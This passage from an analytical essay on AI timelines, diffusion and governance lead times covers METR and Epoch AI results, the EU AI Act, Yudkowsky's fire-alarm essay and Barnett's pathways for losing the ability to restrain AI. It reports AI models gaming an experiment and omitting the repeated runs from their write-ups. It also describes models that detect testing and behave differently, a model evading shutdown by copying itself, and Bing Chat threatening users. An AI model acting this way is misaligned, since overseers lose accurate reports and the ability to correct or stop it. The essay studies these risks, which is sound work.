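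Critics doubt that AI research is so easy to check. Cindy Wu argues that the hard part is choosing a measure of success that a system can't game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and that improvements on narrow measures have often proved general. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve machine translation. This example supports Patel's argument, but people chose the measure and recognised what else the design could do.

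Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", a form of recursive self-improvement that needs no extra chips. Better AI would use the same computing power more efficiently for research, which would produce still better AI, and so on. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks developers are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027.

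Whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the last. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, five rounds take just under two years. If each later round instead takes a quarter longer than the one before, because the easy ideas have gone, five rounds take more than eight years.

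METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic looking for signs that AI progress was accelerating. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

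A pseudonymous blogger gives a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. The speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic had a similar jump in late 2025. If Anthropic's jump came from the same technique a year later, the doubling was a one-off gain and doesn't imply that another will follow.

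In *Updates from METR report*, the AI forecasting researcher Tom Davidson (2026) accepts METR's finding and now expects the automation of AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Extra research labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still come later.

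### A steep fall in loss and a failed experiment

Two results from the autumn of 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions. One concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

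OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

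The steep line covers one company over less than a year. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as the product of two years of research. On this account, human researchers solved an old problem and then applied a backlog of improvements all at once. The published data can't distinguish this from acceleration by AI.

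Loss is also only a partial measure of ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's losses. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use long written answers.

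The other result comes from an Epoch AI experiment, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics processor and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that method.

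On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's omitted them. Two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of the human result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

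These findings are compatible because OpenAI's loss curve reflects everything the company does, including the work of its human researchers and its spending on chips, while Epoch AI tested what a model could achieve alone on one research problem. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments could make a team of people much faster without being able to replace them. The experiment is good evidence that AI research was not fully automated in the summer of 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2028, especially since Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Repeated tests on new problems would show how quickly the 15% is rising.

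### Why effects might take decades

Even if Patel is right about when powerful AI will arrive, its effects on most of society could come much later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society while remaining under human control.

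They divide technological change into four steps. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt the products, and finally the technology spreads through the economy as organisations restructure around it. Each step has its own speed limit, and the large effects come only at the end. Suppose invention takes one year, product development four and the rest fifteen. An AI system that made invention instant would cut the total from twenty years to nineteen.

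People and organisations set the pace of the later steps. A hospital that buys diagnostic software has to test it, train staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and change how doctors share work. Careful organisations move more slowly when the consequences of a mistake would be more serious. Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned their buildings and jobs, and gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power.

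Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that AI's transformative effects would take decades. They offered this as the median outcome and did not assign probabilities to the alternatives. They recommended policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Some recent evidence suggests a gap between AI's measured ability and the useful work it can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

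But software spreads more easily than electric motors because people can try it without rebuilding a factory. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The comparison with electricity is a poor guide to how soon people will use AI, though it may still help predict how soon a bank or a ministry will reorganise around it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in November with more emphasis on rapid progress. They plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first trial.

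Kapoor and colleagues chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but give little weight to the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. Defenders of existing professions and rules often do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both seriously. If AI finds promising drugs faster, for example, clinical trials will still take years, but they treat that as a reason to ask how trials could become faster and remain safe. On this view, the lag is partly a political choice, since a government can shorten it for medicines and lengthen it for uses it considers dangerous.

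### Harms that don't wait for adoption

The diffusion argument is strongest for effects that require millions of people to change how they work. A cyberattack may require only one capable group. The attacks on PHP in October began while many companies were still deciding how to use AI agents, and the victims didn't need to have adopted AI. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that safety measures should be based on capabilities, because a dangerous capability can matter before it is widely used.

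Slow organisations can make such harms worse. A firm that takes years to adopt AI may also take months to install a security update, while attackers can use new tools without waiting for approval. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' call for resilience but weakens any inference that slow diffusion gives governments plenty of time. Attackers still face obstacles that a better model doesn't remove, such as obtaining materials for a biological weapon, so the lag before AI leads to harm varies by type of attack.

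A single developer could also cause harm without selling anything. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, which both invents the AI and is its first user. According to Patel's essay, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A company full of AI researchers is unusually well placed to adopt AI, and few banks or hospitals could reorganise so quickly, so the figure is weak evidence about the wider economy. But one such company would be enough for the loss-of-control scenario.

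Another reply is that AI may remove the bottlenecks. Capable systems could redesign a firm's procedures, train its staff and write the documents that regulators require. Sarma and colleagues accept that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment, and warn against assuming that past gaps will recur.

AI could remove some delays more easily than others. It could prepare a drug application in an afternoon, but measuring whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier measure that reliably predicts survival. Voters, courts and unions may also want some delays, and more capable AI won't necessarily change their minds. People who expect superintelligence to overcome all these obstacles are assuming a great deal about its power, which Kapoor and colleagues dispute. The reply that AI could remove delays is more convincing for paperwork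 and software than for clinical trials or legislation, whose pace depends on more than a shortage of skilled labour.

### What agreement on dates would leave

If everyone accepted that AI will automate AI research in 2030, that the economy will take another fifteen years to reorganise, and that a capable attacker will need only months to use the technology, some disputes would narrow. Anyone who wants to wait because they expect to see dangers in advance would have to explain how a government could respond to an attack within those months.

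Other disputes would continue even if people agreed on when powerful AI will arrive. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that the world needs a serious plan, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They also disagree about how AI systems would treat people after becoming far more numerous and capable than humans. Many company heads and their fiercest critics already expect rapid, sweeping change, but the companies are building the technology while the critics want to slow it down.

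The four positions introduced at the start of the dispute rely on different combinations of dates. The table gives the assumptions that best fit each position, though its supporters don't all share them.

| Position | Assumed arrival | Assumed lag | Expected warning | What would still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with present harms first | The systems that matter already exist | None, since people are being harmed now | Already here, in documented injuries | Whether people harmed today have a stronger claim than possible future victims |
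| Act now against catastrophe | Possibly within a few years | Possibly months, through one attacker or developer | Little or none | Whether advanced systems would escape control, and whether slowing development would help |
| Build resilience while AI spreads | Capabilities keep improving quickly, with no single decisive date | Years or decades for most social effects | Substantial for economic change, less for attacks | Whether to restrain developers or strengthen everyone else |
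| Wait for a demonstrated danger | Gradual, with no agreed date | Long enough to correct course | Clear signs before the worst harm | How much proof should justify a burden on developers |

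## How long institutions need to prepare

The deadline for starting work on a response depends on how long the response takes to put in place, as well as on when the capability is forecast to arrive. If a capability arrives at date *A* and can do harm at once, work on a response that takes *L* years must start by *A* − *L*.

Nobody knows *A*, so the most a government can estimate is its chance of being late. If it starts at time *t*, it finishes at *t* + *L*, and it is late if the capability arrives before then:

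P(late) = P(*A* < *t* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability has a 10% chance of arriving within two years, a 25% chance within four and a 50% chance within ten. If work starts today, a response that takes two years has a 10% chance of being late, one that takes four years has a 25% chance, and one that takes ten years has a 50% chance. Because the formula adds *t* and *L*, cutting a year from the preparation reduces the risk of being late as much as starting a year sooner.

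If the chance that the capability has arrived rises evenly between those dates, putting off the four-year response for two years raises the chance of being late from 25% to about 33%. If the capability still hasn't arrived after those two years, the chance that it arrives in the next four is about 26%, almost the same as at the beginning. Officials may therefore conclude that the delay did no harm and delay again.

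The formula is too strict for harms that develop slowly after a capability appears, since the delay gives a government extra time. It also leaves out the cost of preparing. A 25% chance of being late is a good reason to set up a reporting hotline now, but a much weaker reason to set up a licensing system that could turn out to be unnecessary.

### Lead times in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act gives a real estimate of *L*. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, with rules based on the risk of each use of AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages.

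| Rules | Start date | Time since the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | February 2025 | About 4 years |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | About 4 years |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | About 5 years |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | Over 6 years |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2028 | About 7 years |

The last two dates are postponements. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or marks exams, and their makers need technical standards that explain how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, also attribute the delay to national governments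 being late to set up their own authorities.

Even the postponement took eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time.

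It is debatable when to start counting how long the EU took. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that the EU convened an expert group in 2018 and published a white paper in February 2020. Counting from the white paper, it took six and a half years before the EU could enforce duties on general-purpose models. But the AI Act also covers many other things, from toys to police cameras, and its first draft had no chapter on such models. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it took less than four years.

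Britain set up a smaller institution much faster. Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, its government had created an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Legislation was slower there too, and the government elected in 2024 had not delivered its promised rules for frontier AI when Ritchie and colleagues were writing in 2025.

So *L* depends heavily on the measure. Under the illustrative probabilities above, a project that takes one year and starts today has roughly a 5% chance of being late, compared with about 29% for a law that takes five years and 38% for one that takes seven. A government that expects to need a broad law can shorten the law's *L* by hiring a team of evaluators first, since some of the people who would write and enforce it will already be in place.

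### Waiting for a sign

A government that waits for a sign that powerful AI is close may avoid starting too early, but waiting works only if the sign comes at least *L* years before the capability. If a response takes five years, officials would have to see the sign and believe it at least five years ahead.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used a thought experiment to mock the idea of waiting. In a 2014 article for The Independent, Russell, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek imagined that a superior alien civilisation announces it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity tells the aliens to call when they get here. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, the aliens email a warning that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

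Russell's point doesn't depend on superintelligent AI arriving soon. His timeline was about eighty years, as the economist Robin Hanson quotes it in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book on Overcoming Bias. The comparison with an alien arrival is imperfect because the aliens have told everyone roughly when they are coming, whereas experts dispute whether and when superintelligence will arrive. People are also building AI, so they could slow it down, which they couldn't do to an alien fleet. And the story doesn't show that anyone could do useful work decades ahead.

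Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, took up that last difficulty in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017. He replied that people who think it is too early to prepare for the aliens should be able to produce a schedule of what they would do and how long before the landing they would start, and that those without one are just procrastinating.

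The essay's main argument is about how people react to danger in groups. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under the door, but people respond to it because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

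Yudkowsky predicted that there would be many signs of AGI approaching but no clear warning. Experts can misjudge even their own inventions. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less, while those inside it find the work hard however close they are, because they are always working at the edge of what is possible. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel that had agreed AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing AI would certainly not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered tentative answers.

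The historical examples show that a confident forecast of "fifty years" is weak evidence of whether a technology is near or far, which undermines any plan that depends on experts giving warning. They don't show that AGI was near in 2017. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was. According to the closing lines quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the choice is to act without an alarm or to act too late to help much, if at all.

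Nine years later, experts still disagree, as Yudkowsky predicted. AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet informed people still give dates for full automation that are a decade or more apart. His claim about embarrassment has held up less well, because hundreds of researchers and executives have publicly warned of catastrophe since 2023. But he allowed that such talk might become respectable shortly before the end, so its respectability now doesn't refute the essay.

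A reader on LessWrong, which hosts a copy of the essay, pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Institutions might likewise choose an advance in AI ahead of time, even a fairly arbitrary one, and practice responding to it. They would need to agree on the trigger, but not on how close AGI is.

### The economists' statement

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised "We Must Act Now", a statement of 13 July 2026 that may have been the nearest thing to an alarm that year. Lichtenberg (2026) sets out its three points in *We are driving in the fog*. The first is that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. The second is that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with possible mass job losses as well as large gains in living standards.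 The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand the economics and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argued for preparing early in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The argument assumes only that AI *may* become much more powerful within ten years, which is why economists with quite different forecasts could sign the statement. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and prominent sceptic of claims about AI and productivity, signed it, as did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

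A statement like this can serve partly as a fire alarm, because an official who proposes to prepare for mass unemployment looks less foolish with sixteen Nobel laureates on the same side. But the statement gives no lead time for any measure. Anyone who expects AI to spread over decades could also reply that labour markets will have longer to adjust than Korinek thinks.

It also calls for understanding before institutions, with good reason. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed each job is to AI. The measures differed most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the very workers people want to identify as at risk. A government that wanted to retrain the most exposed workers this year would have trouble deciding whom to train.

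### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Toby Ord considered which kinds of work on catastrophic risks are best done early. He observed that people see distant threats poorly, and called this nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that others would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Other things being equal, this is a reason to work later, when the threat is clearer.

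Three kinds of work are nonetheless more useful when done early. Course setting means finding out whether an effort is going in the wrong direction, and an earlier correction prevents more wasted work. Self-improvement includes training, better organisation and political influence, which are useful for longer if acquired sooner. Growth means using resources now to have more later. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people might yield a hundred hours of future work.

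Ord was less sure about a fourth consideration, serial depth. Some work has to be done in stages, one after another. The EU's high-risk rules had this problem. Companies were waiting for standards that the standards bodies took years to write, and hiring more inspectors in 2026 would not have produced them.

Ord thought it quite plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. Ord advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, and on specific risks after that. The expert survey Ord used gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. The decade ended in 2024, and many forecasts have since moved earlier, so by Ord's reasoning much more work should now go to specific risks than in 2014.

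The essay is about people choosing how to spend their own effort, but its distinctions also apply to governments. Skilled evaluators and a legal power to demand information are general-purpose resources, useful whichever danger turns out to be real. A detailed rule on how to test one kind of model is specific, and a legislature that writes it ten years early is likely to get it wrong. But detailed rules may also take the longest to produce, so some of that work has to start before everyone sees the danger clearly.

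### Losing the ability to restrain AI

For some measures, the deadline may fall before the dangerous capability arrives. In *The Closing Window*, published in August, MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. Under the restraints Barnett considers, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade, and verify one another's compliance. People could still use existing models.

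The plan targets training because it is easier to police than the use of trained models. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Barnett identifies fifteen ways such a plan could become harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each would be.

| Group | Pathway | How it would weaken restraint | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked existing chips | Smuggling, stockpiling and ordinary sales leave enough hidden chips for a large training run | Difficult |
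| Hardware | Untracked new chips | Production spreads beyond today's few factories | Difficult |
| Hardware | Subverted monitoring | Operators fool the systems that check how they use chips, or rivals suspect that they could | Possible |
| Training limits | Distributed training | Developers split one training run across many small, permitted sites | Difficult |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress | Dangerous models need less and less computation | Almost impossible |
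| Training limits | New methods | A more efficient kind of AI, or running models for longer, makes small training runs dangerous | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | Failed research restrictions | Researchers keep finding ways round the limit, perhaps in secret or abroad | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Development | Someone trains a dangerous model, and nobody can verify that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
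| Dangerous models | Release | The developer publishes the model, or thieves copy it | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Autonomous release | A model acquires computing power, copies itself and evades shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence and public support | The economy, the armed forces and ordinary users come to rely on AI | Difficult |
| Politics | Company influence | Developers grow more powerful and lobby against restraint | Possible |
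| Politics | Refused verification | Major powers won't admit inspectors | Possible |
| Politics | Weak enforcement | Leaders won't commit to punishing violations | Possible |
| Politics | Geopolitical change | More countries develop frontier AI, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

Many of the pathways make others worse. Hidden chips, for example, matter more as algorithms improve, because each chip can then do more. Algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, depending on the estimate. Even at the lowest estimate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 of the same chips in four years, if training took as long. The people enforcing a treaty that took four years to negotiate would therefore have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips than its drafters first planned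 for.

Barnett thinks nobody can see the points of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, exactly what it will be able to do. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that no alarm will sound, but Barnett is describing the loss of a policy option, which could come years before any catastrophe.

The paper proposes five measures that would keep restraint possible without imposing it:

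- Track existing AI chips, put tamper-resistant location checks on new ones, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power from large data centres.
- Keep chip production concentrated, using export controls on manufacturing equipment.
- Fund research into monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use and withstand attacks by states.
- Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and protect whistleblowers.
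- Begin sharing information with rival powers, above all between the United States and China.

Barnett says that these measures would cost relatively little today. This is convincing for research grants, reporting and talks between governments, but less so for the chip measures. Under the location rule, chips would have to prove their location to work, and some universities and small firms would no longer be able to buy their own hardware. Chipmakers would lose sales in countries that the export controls excluded.

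The measures also suit some kinds of governance better than others. Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may be of little direct use to a government that relies on legal liability or on developers' own safety reports. Someone who has already ruled out an international limit on training has little reason to keep that option open. The argument is aimed at people who are undecided, and the option's value to them depends on how likely they are to want it.

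### Whether early work will still fit

The lead-time argument holds only if work begun today will suit the technology when it arrives. Otherwise, starting early produces a law that is finished on time but addresses the wrong problem.

The AI Act partly confirms this worry. The 2021 draft sorted AI by use, but a general-purpose model has no single use, so legislators had to add the later chapter. Britain took a similar approach. A government policy paper of July 2022 proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and told regulators to focus on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. ChatGPT appeared four months later and, as Ritchie and colleagues describe, raised fears that this approach was insufficient.

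Both governments nevertheless adapted faster than they could have if they had started from nothing. The EU already had a bill moving through its legislature, so negotiators could add a chapter to it. The 2026 amendment also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators explained that such systems had come into widespread use since they adopted the Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment, whereas a separate law would probably have taken much longer.

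Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities weren't ready, not because the technology had outgrown the rules. This suggests that parts of the preparation started too late or had too few people.

Experts surveyed about the Act in mid-2024 gave similar weight to implementation. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and others over two rounds. In the first round, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only about a third thought the Act's risk-based approach would probably remain appropriate as general-purpose systems improved, while 43% were neutral.

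In the second round, the panel considered what would keep the Act flexible enough to respond to new developments. Enough resources for enforcement came first, with 84% calling them important, followed by powers to update and amend the rules, at 78%. A definition of AI that isn't tied to particular technologies, a standard technique for making laws last, got 61%. The panel was small, included almost nobody from industry, and answered before the EU had enforced anything, so these are informed opinions rather than results. They fit what happened later, when missing standards and unprepared authorities delayed the high-risk rules.

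One respondent said that the Act took years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed and premature. The respondent added that if a government waits until everyone has adopted a technology, the market may have settled into an unsafe pattern that is harder to change.

The premise is therefore sounder for some preparations than for others. Trained staff can move from one kind of model to the next, and a power to demand documents doesn't depend on how a model works. Detailed technical standards are more likely to go out of date. So are Barnett's chip measures, which assume that dangerous models will still need a lot of computation to train. A much more efficient kind of AI would make the measures far less useful, and Barnett rates that development as almost impossible to reverse.

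## Acting before the evidence is in

To be ready in time, a government has to make decisions while it still knows little about the danger. The British scholar David Collingridge described this as half of a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they can't yet see which of its effects they need to prevent. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

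The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that knowledge of a technology's effects comes late because early designs keep changing and many effects appear only after wide use. The technology also becomes harder to control as companies invest in one design and neglect the others. The economist Joshua Gans gives the example of nuclear power in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). Heavy-water reactors were probably safer than light-water reactors and at first had lower running costs. But submarine builders chose light-water reactors, companies built on that work for power stations, and the design was in use almost everywhere by the time the Three Mile Island accident halted new construction.

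Entrenchment isn't inevitable. Governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, even though the alternatives cost more at the time. Collingridge advised spending less effort on predicting effects and favoring decisions that are easy to reverse and correct. This applies to rules as well as technologies, since laws can become entrenched too.

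### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem called the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed to the risks. More than 100 experts provided guidance for the report, which does not recommend policies.

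Collingridge feared that governments would learn of a technology's dangers too late to do much about them, while Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with harm that happens before anyone knows of the danger. A country could avoid Collingridge's problem and still suffer theirs if, for example, it was able to ban a model but had no reason to until the model had helped someone start an epidemic.

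Some of the delay is scientific, because tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave once people use it. In one study, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

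Secrecy also delays evidence. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but they publish only some of this, and governments won't get the rest just by waiting.

### Producing evidence instead of waiting for it

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, and said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also asked a group of scholars for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agreed that the evidence on the most serious risks was inconclusive, but didn't think the state should simply wait for more.

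One argument for acting early is that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Officials can learn from simulations, from experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and from the history of other industries. For example, tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left consumers less able to make informed choices and weakened state efforts to protect them.

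They also recommended policies that generate evidence. Developers would publish information about their safety practices and tests, and the law would protect employees who report dangers and outside evaluators. An adverse event reporting system would collect reports of harm after a model's release. Officials could then check whether an existing agency had the power to respond, which might make a new AI regulator unnecessary.

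The evidence grew while the group was writing. Between its draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. California's SB 53 has since put several of the group's ideas into law, but Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it was too early to know how useful disclosure and incident reporting rules would be.

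Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to the demand for strong evidence before any regulation. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Even when a lack of evidence is a good reason to postpone substantive rules, it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they are how a government learns more.

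Casper and colleagues argue that without such rules, the available evidence will be biased. Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers often advise employees against writing down dangers, since an opponent could use the documents in court. Rare disasters also leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.

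Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, such as registering frontier models, commissioning outside risk assessments and documenting how to shut a system down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States and Britain each had only one, a government institute that studies AI. California and New York have since filled some of the American gap.

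Developers could object that fifteen sets of paperwork are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This reply is weaker for small developers, who have made no such promises and have fewer lawyers. Another objection is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the disclosed facts persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They are right in principle, although a company that reports every incident may look more dangerous than one that doesn't look for incidents.

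Their comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is less convincing. Those industries did call for more research to delay regulation, but the danger proved real in both cases. People have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small. Bommasani and colleagues cite the same two industries but decline to infer that AI companies share their motives. The argument for process rules depends on the rules being informative and imposing little burden, not on that inference, and many people who oppose stronger measures could accept it.

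### Option value

Substantive rules are harder to justify this way because they cost more. Economists have a method for comparing a costly decision now with a better-informed one later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, but a decision to preserve it can be reversed later. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to hold off on building, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* reached a similar conclusion the same year. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

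Option value can favour postponing a rule as well as restraining a new technology, because the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. A government that builds a licensing agency, for example, may be unable to abolish it or recover the money spent.

A small example shows how the answer can change. Suppose a new kind of model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a government will find out in a year whether it is. A temporary rule would cost 1 unit and prevent any harm during that year. Without the rule, a dangerous model would have a 30% chance of causing a loss of 100 units in that time. If the model proves dangerous, the government will impose a rule next year regardless, so its decision now doesn't affect later costs.

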